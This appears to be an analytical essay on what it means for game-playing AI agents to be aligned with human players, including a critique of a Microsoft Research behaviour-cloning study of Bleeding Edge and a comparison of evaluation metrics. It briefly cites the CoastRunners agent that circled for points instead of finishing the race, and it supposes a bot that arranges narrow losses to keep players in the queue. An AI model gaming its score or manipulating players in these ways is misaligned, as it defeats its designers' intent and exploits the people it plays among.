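# Human-AI alignment in large-scale multiplayer games: whose behaviour and preferences an AI agent should match

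## What does it mean for a game agent to be aligned with human players?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) defines AI alignment as the project of making an AI system act reliably in keeping with the values of one or more people. People usually picture alignment with a single user, and judge the system by whether its response to a request was what that user wanted. In an online multiplayer game, the system acts among many people at once, most of whom are strangers to each other and about half of whom want it to lose.

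Suppose two teams of four are playing a game with rules close to those of *Bleeding Edge*, a combat game from the studio Ninja Theory. Each team scores by collecting power cells from around the map and carrying them to marked platforms, while the other team tries to stop it. People fill seven of the eight places. The eighth, on the blue team, belongs to an AI player, meaning a computer-controlled participant in a place that a human could fill (players usually say "bot"). Two minutes from the end, the AI player is carrying most of blue's cells and is next to its team's healer when three opponents come round a corner. If the AI player stays to fight, both blue players will probably be defeated and the cells will be lost. If it runs, it will escape with the cells, but the healer will be defeated.

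Whether an AI player "aligned with human players" should run depends on what "aligned" means and which humans are meant. Researchers have not agreed on a definition. In *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 400 papers and argued that the lack of a clear, shared understanding of "alignment" is holding the field back.

### How an AI player learns from recordings

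An AI player's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions. The policy is usually a neural network that takes in the current situation (say, the last couple of seconds of screen images) and gives a probability for every available action, such as pushing the stick left or pressing the attack button. This describes behaviour in very fine detail. Sharma, Davidson and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games*, compare it to describing how someone fetches a snack by listing each step between the living room and the kitchen.

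Behaviour cloning is the most direct way to give a policy human habits. A developer collects recordings of human matches and splits them into pairs of what the player saw and what the player did next. Training then makes the policy more likely to choose the human's action by minimising the average of −log π(a | s) over the pairs, where s is the situation, a is the human's action and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to that action. Suppose the recorded players ran from a certain kind of situation eight times in ten. The error is lowest when the policy gives "run" a probability of 0.8 in that situation. The error does not depend on whether the players won or whether running was sensible.

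Researchers test how the policy plays by running rollouts, in which the network repeatedly receives the game screen and picks an action. In a rollout, the agent's earlier actions determine what it faces next, so a policy can be good at predicting the next human action and still produce matches that look nothing like human ones. Sharma and colleagues therefore compared rollouts with human play of *Bleeding Edge*, and by "aligned" they meant only that the agent's behaviour was distributed like human behaviour.

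### Four meanings of "aligned"

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Iason Gabriel, 2020) lists six things an agent might be aligned with: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her objective interests, and what the agent morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. A well-known example of the gap between instructions and intentions comes from the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, where an agent trained to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

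Gabriel's list needs some adjustment to fit a match. Instructions and intentions matter less, because nobody in the match has the standing to direct the AI player. Values mostly take the form of norms that players hold one another to, which is close to one of Gabriel's own descriptions of values as shared ideals that help a community solve its collective problems. The list also omits resemblance to human play, which is often the goal itself in research on games. Gabriel treats imitation as a technique, and warns that it does not avoid the moral question, since somebody must still decide whose behaviour to learn from and whether to leave out people who behave badly.

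An AI player can be aligned with human players in four senses: it can act as they do, follow their norms, satisfy their preferences or serve their interests. Each sense needs a reference group, the people whose behaviour, norms or preferences the agent should match. Whether the retreat at the corner counts as aligned depends on which sense is used.

One meaning of alignment is that the agent acts as players do. If players run from a fight eight times in ten, the agent should run eight times in ten. If it ran every time because that is the most common choice, a population of such agents would be less varied than the players it imitates. No single retreat is right or wrong in this sense, so alignment has to be judged by how often the agent runs. The right frequency depends on the reference group, since beginners may run from nearly everything and experienced teams may hardly ever leave a healer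 behind.

**Following their norms.** *Social norms and social influence* (McDonald and Crandall, 2015) uses a distinction from Robert Cialdini and colleagues between descriptive norms, which summarise how a group behaves, and injunctive norms, which concern what most people approve or disapprove of. The two can conflict within a group. Suppose most players run when three opponents attack their healer, but most also think badly of anyone who does this and tell him so in the chat. The descriptive norm is then to run, while the injunctive norm is to stay. An agent trained to imitate recorded play learns the descriptive norm, but it learns the injunctive norm only to the extent that disapproval has already changed what players do.

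If alignment means **satisfying players' preferences**, whether the agent is aligned depends on whose preferences count, and how much. The healer wants the AI player to stay. The other two people on the blue team want it to run so that the cells get home. The three opponents want it to stay and be beaten.

**Serving their interests.** What is good for the healer may differ from what she wants. Suppose she is a beginner who keeps wandering off from her team and has not learned to stop because she is rescued every time. Then it is better for her as a player if the agent runs instead of rescuing her, although she will be annoyed. If she is also about to give up the game because nobody ever helps her, a rescue is better, assuming that giving up the game would be bad for her, which is debatable. The right choice depends on facts about her life after the match, which no recording of the match contains.

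### What makes a rule a norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains why people follow social norms using both what people commonly do and what they hold each other to. In *Norms in the Wild* (2016), she defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they believe most people in their reference network follow it (an empirical expectation) and most people in that network think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation). The reference network is the set of people whose conduct and opinion matter to someone for the decision at hand, whether or not they are present. For example, a player may care a great deal what her regular squad would think of her leaving a healer, and not at all what seven strangers think.

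A designer or researcher picks an agent's reference group, which can be a poor match for a player's reference network, the people that player looks to. For example, an agent might be trained to match all players in Europe and then placed among friends who have played together for years. It has then learned to match people whose opinion those friends ignore.

Bicchieri distinguishes social norms from customs and descriptive norms. A custom is something people do because it meets their own needs, whatever others do, like putting up an umbrella. She uses "descriptive norm" more narrowly than usual, to cover only what people do because they expect others to do it. Running from the corner could be any of the three. It may be a custom, if players run because dying is a nuisance. It may be a descriptive norm, if they run because they expect the healer to run too and don't want to be left behind.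 In a tough league it may even be a social norm, if they run because the team expects whoever has the cells to save them and will blame anyone who doesn't. The recordings would show the same retreat in all three cases.

If players are told that healers now always hold their ground, those who ran for fear of being left behind have a reason to stay, while those who ran to avoid dying do not. A cloned policy learns to retreat without learning which condition the retreat depends on, unless the recordings happen to include matches played under both expectations. To find out which condition applies, researchers have to ask players what they expect or change those expectations in an experiment.

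Norms can also differ from what people privately think. A rule survives as long as everyone expects everyone else to enforce it, even if most people no longer believe in it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Norms in the Wild* highlights its importance for anyone trying to change a harmful practice. It also matters for an AI player. Players might abuse anyone who retreats, believing that this is what players do, even though few of them think a retreat deserves it. An agent that joined in would follow the norm but please very few players.

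Other philosophers dispute Bicchieri's account. John Lawless, in *Social Norms and Social Practices*, objects that it defines norms through individuals' attitudes and preferences, which he thinks cannot be prior to norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Social Norms* (2011, revised 2023) describes the view of Geoffrey Brennan and three co-authors, who treat accountability as central and hold that norms are what allow people to praise and blame one another. On Bicchieri's account, a cloned agent that stays with the healer conforms to a norm without following it, since it has no expectations about what others think it should do. If accountability is what counts, we need to find out whether players blame a bot for running as they would blame a person.

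### What players say they want and what they choose

Players' preferences are hard to establish because stated and revealed preferences often differ. A stated preference is what people say they want, for instance in a survey after the match. A revealed preference is what they seem to want judging by their choices, such as whom they team up with again and how many hours they play. The healer, for example, may say that good teammates never run, but run herself whenever she has the cells. Bicchieri cites many findings that people's general attitudes predict their behaviour weakly, if at all.

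It is tempting to trust the choices over the words, but choices need interpreting. The standard tool is the Boltzmann model, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out and criticise. It takes people to be noisily rational, so that the probability of choosing option c grows with how much they value it:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here E[U(c)] is the expected value of option c to the person, and β measures how reliably she picks what she values. She chooses at random when β = 0 and comes closer to always choosing the best option as β grows.

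Under this model, if a player runs from the corner 80 per cent of the time and stays 20 per cent, the ratio of the two probabilities is 4, so the difference in value between running and staying must be ln 4 / β. With β = 1, that is about 1.4 units in favour of running. With β = 0.5, which describes a player who makes more mistakes, the same record implies about 2.8 units. With β = −1, it implies that she prefers to stay by 1.4 units and is systematically bad at getting what she wants. That reading is absurd, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that even a preference for simpler explanations does not rule out such readings. Ruling them out requires an assumption about how rational the player is. In a fast game this assumption matters a lot, because a player may retreat only because of slow reactions or a bad connection.

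Even a correct reading of someone's choices may be a poor guide to how to treat her. Gabriel points out that people choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or a habit of discounting the future too steeply, and that people who have had little learn to want little. Similarly, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a person may click on a link without benefiting from it and without the click reflecting her values. Hours played can mislead in the same way. A bot tuned to keep people in the queue might increase their hours by arranging narrow losses that make one more match hard to resist, and it would score very well on a crude revealed-preference measure of alignment.

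### Seven people and nobody in charge

Gabriel developed his distinctions mainly for one person and one agent, and *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that alignment research has tended to assume a single human operator. Several things change when a match has seven people.

Players on opposing teams have conflicting interests, and the game is built around that conflict. Gabriel lists the fact that people sometimes want to see others fail as one of the problems with using preferences as a guide. An assistant can reasonably ignore most such wishes. But in a match between two teams of four, every player wants the other team to fail, and an agent that ignored those wishes would have no reason to play. The designer therefore has to distinguish wanting to beat the red team from wanting to drive one of its members out of the game in tears. Adding everyone's preferences together does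 not help much. If all eight players were people who wanted equally badly to win, one team's gain would cancel the other's loss, and the total would be the same whoever won. The total could still favour an exciting match over a dull one, but it could not be used to decide whether blue's carrier should run.

The right action also depends on what other people are going to do. Some of this is harmless coordination. If blue always regroups at the left-hand platform, the AI player should go left, and had blue settled on the right it should go right. That is a convention, one of several workable arrangements that people keep to because others do, and nobody gains by breaking it. Staying in a fight is harder, because there is something to gain by leaving. The Stanford Encyclopedia models situations of this kind with the prisoner's dilemma, and then shows how, on Bicchieri's theory, a norm changes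 the game. Applied to two teammates in a losing fight, with 3 for the best outcome and 0 for the worst, the payoffs to one of them look like this:

| What the two teammates do | Payoff with no norm | Payoff when a norm of staying exists |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay | 2 | 3 |
| I stay, my teammate runs | 0 | 0 |
| I run, my teammate stays | 3 | 1 |
| Both run | 1 | 2 |

With no norm, a player does better by running whatever her teammate does, so both run and get 1 each when they could have had 2. With the norm, she does better by matching what she expects her teammate to do. If she thinks he will stay with probability q, staying is worth 3q to her and running is worth 2 − q, so she should stay when q is above one half.

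The agent cannot see q on the screen at the corner. If it stands its ground among people who always run, it wastes the cells, and if it runs among people who always stand, it loses fights its team would have won. The agent's behaviour also affects what people expect. The encyclopedia gives the example of an honest community into which a large band of thieves moves: people stop expecting honesty, and then stop being honest. A studio can put the same policy into thousands of matches at once. If bots ran often enough, players could likewise stop expecting teammates to stay, and then stop staying themselves, so the agent would have changed the norm it was built to match. This is an extrapolation from the theory and would need testing.

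Finally, no single person directs the agent. The healer may signal for help while another teammate signals for the cells. The studio that runs the agent also has its own goals, some of which concern revenue. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* discusses whether developers should consider only the user or other affected people too, but in a match it is unclear who the user is.

### The place the AI player fills

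Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should meet normative standards suited to their social role, and that the people with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. Their main example is a general-purpose assistant. An AI player can have several roles, and each suggests a different group of people whose behaviour and preferences it should match.

An agent that plays as a teammate has to be predictable and reliable to the other three players on its team. This suggests matching it to the people it will actually play with, at their skill level and with their current habits. Their injunctive norms, or beliefs about how players should behave, also matter a lot, because a healer is entitled to expect things from a teammate that she can't expect from anyone else.

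The red team has no such claim on the AI player, which is their opponent. Its loyalty to the healer matters to them only if it makes the fight better or worse. They can reasonably ask that good play be able to beat it and that it not rely on superhuman reflexes. The natural reference group for its behaviour is human opponents of about their own strength.

An AI agent sometimes takes over a disconnected player's character until she returns. The reference group is then that one player, so an average over a hundred thousand other players is of little use. If she never abandons a healer, the agent should stay with the healer too, even if nine in ten players would run. Her teammates might still prefer an agent that plays better than she does.

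An AI player that acts a character should match its audience's idea of a convincing person of that kind, rather than the way most people play. If the writers have made it a cowardly mercenary, it should run away from the healer, and players might enjoy hating it for that.

An AI player can have several of these roles in the same match. It may be a teammate to three people, an opponent to four, and a stand-in for a player whose connection failed. A studio that asks only for a "human-like" bot has not chosen among these roles, so the choice depends on which recordings went into the training data.

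## How did one study compare an AI agent with 100,000 human matches?

Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft Research had recordings of about 100,000 games of *Bleeding Edge*. They trained an AI agent to imitate the players, then compared the agent with the players on whether they fight or run, go straight for the power cells, and stay near their team. They concluded that the agent was not aligned with humans. Some of their evidence is good, but a lot of it comes from an experiment in which a person's play might not have looked human either.

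### The game and the agent

All the games were in Power Collection, a mode with one phase for collecting power cells and another for depositing them at the active platforms. While collecting, each team decides whether to gather the cells near its base or look farther away. Each player picks one of 13 characters. Damage characters kill quickly, tanks absorb damage and protect their teammates, and support characters heal. The comparison with the agent uses one character of each type: Daemon (damage), Makutu (tank) and ZeroCool (support).

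The agent is a neural network with about 222 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its input is the last 128 screen images, each 128 by 128 pixels, without sound. One part of the network turns each image into a list of 1,024 numbers. The other part, a transformer, is the type of network used in language models, and it predicts the human's next controller input from those lists. The controller has 12 buttons and two sticks. The researchers divided each stick's horizontal and vertical positions into 11 steps each, so the network has 12 + 4 × 11 = 56 outputs.

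The researchers trained the agent by behaviour cloning on 57,661 recordings, each of one player's continuous play, totalling 7,907 hours. Training took six days on 16 graphics processors, and they stopped it before the network had gone through all the recordings once. They present the agent as a proof of concept to illustrate their way of comparing agents with people. It dates from 2024, so its weaknesses are poor evidence about what a larger or better-trained agent would do now.

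To see how the agent plays, Sharma and colleagues ran 600 one-minute rollouts. Each started from a random moment in a recorded match, with the agent controlling one character. For the whole minute, each of the other seven characters repeated its human player's last action, so a character that had been running forward kept running forward. These characters lost health when the agent hit them but did not react in any other way.

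### What counts as fighting or running

The researchers wanted to describe play in terms that mean the same thing for a person and a network, such as "attacks" and "runs away". They did this with task-sets, an idea from research on human cognition. Each task-set is a short program that checks two conditions at every time step, using facts about the game such as the characters' positions and remaining health. The affordance condition is met when a player could attempt something, and the completion condition is met when the player counts as having done it.

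These are the definitions for fighting and fleeing when the nearest enemy is healthy. Distances are in the game's own units.

| | Attack a healthy enemy | Run from a healthy enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Affordance | The nearest enemy is within 2,100 units and has over 50% of its health, and the player is moving towards it | The nearest enemy is within 2,100 units and has over 50% of its health |
| Completion | The player deals damage or gets credit for a kill on that time step | The player is moving away from the nearest enemy, which is within 3,500 units |

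The comparison uses only moments when both affordance conditions hold, so the player always starts out approaching the enemy. It measures whether she then lands a hit or turns back.

Three more pairs of task-sets cover an enemy with less than half its health, an enemy with more health than a player who has just taken damage, and an enemy with less health than such a player. Sharma and colleagues chose all the definitions and thresholds by hand, using their knowledge of the game and the data. They wanted to show what the method could do without depending on how well a program could discover task-sets.

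The definitions make fleeing much easier to complete than fighting. Suppose the game's record has 60 time steps a second, as the training videos do, and a player in a brawl lands two hits in one second while stepping backwards for half of it. She deals damage on 2 time steps and moves away from the enemy on 30, so she completes "flight" fifteen times as often as "fight", although she is fighting the whole time. This may be why every human in the study appeared more inclined to flee than to fight. The researchers put little weight on that result and compared players with each other, which is the sensible way to use these numbers.

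The fight and flight conditions also don't depend on whether the player can see the enemy. A player who walks towards a wall with an opponent behind it, then turns round because of the wall, counts as having fled.

### From moments to a single ratio

For each pair of task-sets, the researchers found all the time steps at which both were available. They then looked at what happened afterwards, up to the point when the tasks became available again, and calculated this for every delay x:

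P(completion at t + x | both available at t) = (number of completions x steps after both were available) ÷ (number of time steps at which both were available)

Suppose a player has 1,000 time steps at which she could attack or run, and for 20 of them she deals damage exactly five steps later. Her fight curve has a height of 20 / 1,000 = 0.02 at x = 5. Repeating the calculation for every delay gives the whole fight curve, and the same method gives a flight curve.

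Adding up the heights gives the area under each curve. If her fight curve adds up to 0.10 and her flight curve to 0.50, her ratio of fight to flight is 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.2. Another player with the same flight total but 0.20 for fight has a ratio of 0.4. Both players run more than they fight, but by this measure he is twice as inclined to fight.

The area is the average number of time steps with a completion per opportunity. It can exceed 1, so it isn't a probability, because a long retreat adds to it at every step. The ratio also doesn't show how often a player fights or flees. A player with 0.01 for fight and 0.05 for flight has the same ratio of 0.2, but she mostly walks past her enemies without doing either.

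This calculation does not include the healer at the corner. If the AI player runs from the three opponents with the cells, that counts as flight whether the healer is beside it or across the map. Two players could therefore have the same ratio even if one always abandons healers and the other never does.

### Thirty-six numbers and a map

For each of the four pairs, the researchers recorded nine numbers per player. Three are the fight curve's area, its highest point and the delay at which it peaks. Three are the same measurements for the flight curve, and the last three are the ratios of fight to flight for each measurement. This gives 36 numbers per player (4 × 9).

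Points in 36 dimensions can't be drawn directly, so Sharma and colleagues used UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) to show each player as a point on a flat map. UMAP tries to place players with similar numbers close together. It does this fairly well, so two adjacent points probably represent players with similar habits. It does not preserve distances in general, so a gap twice as wide need not mean twice the difference, and the axes have no units.

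It also measures closeness relative to how crowded each part of the data is, so a hundred nearly identical players can take up as much of a map as a hundred very different ones. The size of the cloud therefore doesn't show how much the players vary.

The researchers coloured the human map by each player's ratio of fight to flight areas and found that players with similar ratios lay near each other. When they coloured it by game score, they found no such pattern. They took this to mean that fighting and fleeing shape the space of human behaviour while success does not. The method partly explains this result, because the ratios were among the 36 numbers used to make the map and the scores weren't. But including the ratios doesn't guarantee a pattern, since the map of the agent's movements towards and away from power cells was made by the same procedure and showed no pattern by ratio.

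The study describes projecting the humans and the agent onto the same "behavioral manifold", but it presents one map of the humans and another of the AI rollouts, and describes no step that fits the two together or places the rollouts on the human map. The researchers seem to have fitted the maps separately. If so, a position on one map has no counterpart on the other, and comparing their shapes is meaningless. Readers can still compare the colours if both maps use the same colour scale, but the colours only show the ratios, which can be compared without a map.

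### Fighting and running away

The comparison included 123 people who had each played the character Daemon in at least three games. They played 637 of these games in total, about five each, and each person appears on the map as one point showing their average. The AI data came from 116 one-minute rollouts with the same character, each counted as a separate player.

All of the human players ran more than they fought, but some were clearly more aggressive than others. The agent hardly ever completed a fight, and it tended to flee in nearly all of its rollouts. Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis with other characters and reached the same conclusion.

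The task-sets match what the game's designers intended, which is some reason to trust them as a description of human play. Damage characters fight the most, support characters heal the most, and tanks are the best suited to carrying cells. The task-sets also show people fighting more when allies are nearby, as one would expect in a team game.

The agent's low score is harder to interpret. Completing a fight requires a hit, so a player who attacks and misses looks the same as one who never attacked. The agent's network receives the game at 128 by 128 pixels, so it may well have bad aim, which would look like timidity. Counting how often the agent pressed an attack button near an enemy would help distinguish bad aim from timidity.

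Freezing the other players could have biased the result in either direction. An enemy who stands still should be easier to hit, which makes the agent's failure to hit anyone more striking. But two of the four pairs of task-sets apply only when the player has just taken damage, and a frozen opponent does damage only if it froze mid-attack. For those two pairs, which supply half of the 36 numbers, the agent may have had few opportunities in a minute, and those may have been unrepresentative.

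Rare hits also make the rollouts look more alike than they are. If the agent lands no hits in most of its one-minute runs, the ratio is zero in all of those runs, even if the agent behaved differently in each.

### Going for the power cells

The exploring and exploiting task-sets are based on movement. When a player is more than 2,100 units from every visible cluster of power cells, moving towards the nearest cluster counts as exploiting and moving away from it counts as exploring. Two similar pairs of rules apply to a player who is already carrying cells, one for the nearest active platform and one for the nearest inactive platform.

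Humans exploited much more than they explored. The agent completed both about equally often.

Any movement away from the nearest cells counts as exploring, even when a player is skipping them for a bigger cluster or turning back to help a teammate. A player who wanders without a goal will move towards the cells about half the time and away from them the other half, and so will appear to balance exploration and exploitation perfectly. The agent may have been doing this.

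A second experiment with the same game, also at Microsoft Research, makes that more plausible. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained another agent by behaviour cloning on 9,875 hours of play. They tested it on a much simpler task, getting from the starting point to one of three jumppads, which launch players onto the main part of the map. A good player needs about ten seconds for this, but the agent succeeded in only 56 per cent of 1,000 attempts. The researchers suspected that its situation differed too much from its training data. For example, it started each attempt with no memory of preceding play, whereas in training there had always been some. After further training on just 300 selected recordings of people reaching a jumppad, it succeeded 89 per cent of the time.

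The frozen players are less of a worry here than for fighting, because heading for a pile of power cells doesn't depend much on how others react. If anything, I expect frozen rivals to make it easier, since they don't compete for the cells.

 
This makes the agent's aimlessness around power cells the most convincing evidence in the study that it played differently from people.

### Staying with the team

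The third comparison is about whether players stay with their teammates. A player with no teammate within 3,500 units counts as playing solo until they come within 2,100 units of a teammate, which counts as regrouping.

| Character | Human games | Human solo share | AI rollouts | AI solo share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daemon (damage) | 2,059 | 44.3% | 116 | 73.7% |
| ZeroCool (support) | 1,340 | 31.2% | 210 | 70.0% |
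| Makutu (tank) | 871 | 34.6% | 208 | 70.4% |

The gap is between 29 and 39 percentage points, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that the agent mostly plays alone while people play with their allies. Given the affordance condition, these percentages can only be shares of what happens once a player is already isolated, although Sharma and colleagues describe them as shares of playing time. A player who never leaves her team therefore isn't counted. Being near a teammate is also not the same as cooperating with one.

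The frozen players distort this comparison most. To regroup, players have to close a gap of at least 1,400 units. In a human match, either player can do this, and often a teammate comes to help or both are heading for the same platform. The agent's teammates could not come back for it. If the nearest one had frozen while running in the opposite direction, the agent had at most a minute to catch a character that would never turn round. A person in that position would probably have had a high solo share too. We can't tell from the table how much of the difference is due to the agent and how much to its teammates.

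The differences between characters are more informative, because all the rollouts had the same handicap. Human solo shares differ by 13 points across the three characters, with the healer ZeroCool staying closest to the team. The agent's shares are in the same order but differ by less than 4 points. The agent may have learned little about what a healer is for, or immobile teammates may have raised all three figures to about the same level.

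The agent may also have had trouble telling where its teammates were. Human players have a small map in the top right corner of the screen, but it can't have been very legible in an image 128 pixels wide.

### Why the AI players resembled each other

The study found that humans vary while AI players tend towards uniformity, but it compared 123 different people with 116 AI players that were all the same network. Sharma and colleagues counted each rollout as a different player because the network chooses its actions partly at random. By that reasoning, 116 separate minutes from one woman's Daemon games would count as 116 players, and they might also look rather uniform.

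Behaviour cloning can remove the differences between people even when it works perfectly. Suppose half the players take 20 per cent of their chances to fight and the other half take 60 per cent. If nothing in the network's input distinguishes the two groups, its training error is lowest when it gives fighting a probability of 0.4. The agent will then take about 40 per cent of its chances in every rollout, which matches the human average even though no player in the example fights at that rate.

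To do better, the network would have to infer from recent play which kind of player it is imitating. The training set has 1,707,997,180 frames over 7,907.4 hours, or 60 frames a second, so the 128 frames available to the network cover about 2.1 seconds.

That is enough time for perhaps one decision to fight or run. If the player has just fought once, the probability that she is one of the aggressive ones rises from 0.5 to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, and the network should give fighting a probability of 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5 at the next opportunity. Two seconds later, the network no longer has that evidence. If its memory covered ten opportunities and she had fought in six, the probability that she is aggressive would be about 0.98, and the network could keep playing like an aggressive player. The short memory alone could therefore account for much of the uniformity.

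An agent with a short memory can still show some kinds of variety. The agent that Jelley and colleagues trained could look back only about three seconds, yet it used all three jumppads in proportions similar to those of the human players. The likely reason is that the choice of jumppad is visible on the screen, unlike a trait such as aggressiveness. Once a character starts running towards the left-hand jumppad, that jumppad is in front of it, and the obvious thing to do is to keep going.

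It is also unclear how much of the human variation came from personal style. The researchers looked at 23 people who had played at least three games with both Daemon and ZeroCool. Of the 16 who tended to flee as Daemon, 9 (56 per cent) also tended to flee as ZeroCool. Of the 7 who tended to fight as Daemon, 4 (57 per cent) tended to flee as ZeroCool. How someone played one character therefore did not help predict how they would play the other. With 23 people this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the differences on the map may have as much to do with the character, the opponents and luck as with temperament.

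The uniformity would still be a problem if a studio filled thousands of places with this one policy, because players would keep meeting the same cautious teammate. But we should expect uniform behaviour from one network with a two-second memory, and it does not show that the network failed to learn what it was trained on.

### Which humans?

The study compared the agent with a smaller, more specific group of people than "humans" or "100,000 games" suggests. The agent learned from everyone in the 57,661 recordings, but the fight-or-flight comparison measured it against only the 123 people with at least three games as Daemon. Their 637 games are less than a third of the 2,059 Daemon games in the solo comparison. The human figures for solo play cover 8,811 games across nine characters.

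Requiring three games leaves out people who tried Daemon once or twice and gave up, many of whom were presumably beginners. Measuring someone's style does require several games, since one would be mostly noise. But as a result, the researchers judged the agent's fighting by the standard of regulars, although it had learned from a mixture of newcomers and regulars. Daemon is also an unusual choice because its players had the highest solo share of all nine characters.

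The researchers also say their results show that AI models trained to predict the next step may not be aligned by default, and may need further training on selected examples or human feedback. That may be true, but results from one small agent that had not finished a single pass through its training data aren't enough to establish a claim about AI in general.

### What a fair repeat would need

The easiest improvement would be to compare the agent's minute of play with what the human did from the same starting point. This requires no new play, because every rollout started from a moment in a recorded match, and the recording usually includes the human's next minute. The agent and the human would then have the same starting position, character and amount of time.

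This would not solve the problem of the frozen players. Ideally, people would fill the other seven places and respond to the agent as they would to anyone else. If that is too expensive, the researchers could ask people to play among frozen characters for a minute. If the human solo share then rose from 44 to 70 per cent, the frozen characters would explain most of the agent's apparent preference for playing alone.

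A test of variety needs more than one AI player. Sharma and colleagues suggest dividing the recordings by style of play and training a separate agent on each part, to produce agents that behave in a particular way. This would also improve the comparison, because researchers could compare the differences between agents with those between people. A network with a longer memory might achieve the same thing without dividing the data.

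The agent's distance from people should also be judged against the distance between two random halves of the human players, since those halves will not match exactly either. Splitting each person's games in two would show whether individual styles are stable enough to be worth copying. The researchers should put the humans and the agent on one map, or compare the ratios directly, and check whether the results hold when the thresholds change. If the agent looks timid when "near" means 2,100 units but not when it means 1,500, its apparent timidity comes from the choice of threshold.

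Sharma and colleagues hoped that later versions would discover task-sets automatically, which would make the method easier to use in other games. They also suggested looking inside the network for components that correspond to traits such as aggression. Jelley and colleagues used a simpler measure. After training their agent with a reward model to favour one jumppad, they counted how often it reached each one. This measure covers far less of the game than task-sets do, but it doesn't require anyone to choose a threshold for whether a character took the left jumppad.

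## How else can agreement with human play be measured, and what does each measure miss?

Besides defining task-sets, researchers can test how well an agent predicts a player's next action, compare statistics from whole matches, ask people to judge, or train a program to tell people and agents apart. These methods can give conflicting results about the same agent. In *Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players*, Durst, Xie and colleagues (2024) compared three bots for the team shooter *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*. Human evaluators rated one bot the least human of the three, even though its survival times were the closest to those of human players.

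### Predicting the next action

The easiest test to run needs only recordings of human play that the developers kept out of training. Researchers give the policy each recorded situation and compare its prediction with what the player did. Accuracy is the share of situations in which the player took the policy's most likely action. Log-likelihood is the average of ln π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy assigns to the player's action a in situation s. It equals the training loss of behaviour cloning with the sign reversed.

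Accuracy is a poor measure of how often an agent will do something. If players run eight times in ten and stay otherwise, a policy that gives running a probability of 0.8 and one that gives it 0.99 both have an accuracy of 80 per cent, because they rank running first. But in a match, the 0.99 policy would hardly ever stay. The training error does separate them, at 0.50 for the 0.8 policy and 0.93 for the 0.99 policy, compared with 0.69 for a policy that flips a coin.

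No policy can get an error below 0.50 here without more information about who will run, because players in the same situation act differently. In a real game nobody knows this minimum, since exactly the same situation rarely occurs twice. An error of 0.6 could therefore come from a nearly perfect model of unpredictable players or a poor model of predictable ones.

A policy can also predict a player's commands well by repeating the last one. The bot that Durst and colleagues trained chooses one of 97 movement commands (a direction, a speed and whether to jump) eight times a second. If a player changes command once a second, a policy that always repeats the last command is right seven times in eight. In a match, that policy would get stuck at the first wall because it never changes direction. Durst and colleagues dealt with this by giving their policy only the current state of the game. When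 they added earlier states, the bots' positions, kill locations and survival times became less human-like, although their shots per kill became more so.

Prediction tests also put the policy back on the human's path after every mistake, which doesn't happen in a match. A round in the Counter-Strike study lasted up to 40 seconds, or 320 decisions. A policy might have a 1 per cent chance at each decision of going somewhere no recorded player went, such as behind a crate where it gets stuck. In a prediction test, it would make about three such errors in 320 decisions. If it played the round itself and never found its way back, it would spend an average of about 225 of the 320 decisions in situations for which it has no examples.

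This is the worst case, as real agents often recover. Durst and colleagues added small random shifts to the recorded positions during training, which should help a policy cope with small deviations. The problem is also less serious in chess, where a player makes only a few dozen decisions per game.

### Distances between distributions

Researchers can instead let the agent play and compare the results with those of human matches. They pick a quantity, such as the number of attacks in ten fights, and count how often each value occurs among people and among runs of the agent. Then they need a measure of how far apart the two distributions are.

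One such number is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(x) is how often humans produce the value x and Q(x) is how often the agent does, then

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the amount by which the agent's probabilities raise the prediction error above the floor. For the coin-flipping policy above it is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19, and for the policy that runs 99 per cent of the time it is 0.93 − 0.50 = 0.43. It is zero only if the agent's distribution is the same as the human one. Swapping the two distributions can change its value, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.

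The KL divergence ignores how close two values are. If every human attacks in exactly nine fights out of ten, an agent that always attacks in exactly eight and an agent that never attacks both have infinite divergence from the humans. *Learn A Flexible Exploration Model for Parameterized Action Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes a similar objection about models that predict how a game will change. When a model's predictions don't overlap with reality at all, the KL divergence doesn't show whether they are slightly or wildly wrong.

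The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, does take similarity into account. If we picture each distribution as a heap of earth, it is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it moves. For counts, the formula is

W = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|

where F_P(k) is the share of humans with at most k attacks, F_Q(k) is the same share for the agent, and the sum runs over every k. This is the area between the two cumulative curves, as *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) illustrates. In the example above, it is 1 for the agent that attacks eight times and 9 for the agent that never attacks.

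Now suppose that half the human players attack with probability 0.9 in each fight and the other half with probability 0.1, while the agent attacks with probability 0.5. Over ten fights, we get:

| | Humans | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of attacks | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| Share with 4, 5 or 6 attacks | 1% | 66% |
| Share with 0, 1, 9 or 10 attacks | 74% | 2% |

The agent's and the humans' attack counts have exactly the same average but different spreads. The Wasserstein distance between the two sets of counts is about 2.8, so we would have to change the agent's counts by an average of 2.8 attacks per ten fights to match the humans'. The KL divergence, about 3.0, also shows a mismatch, but it can't be converted into a number of attacks in this way.

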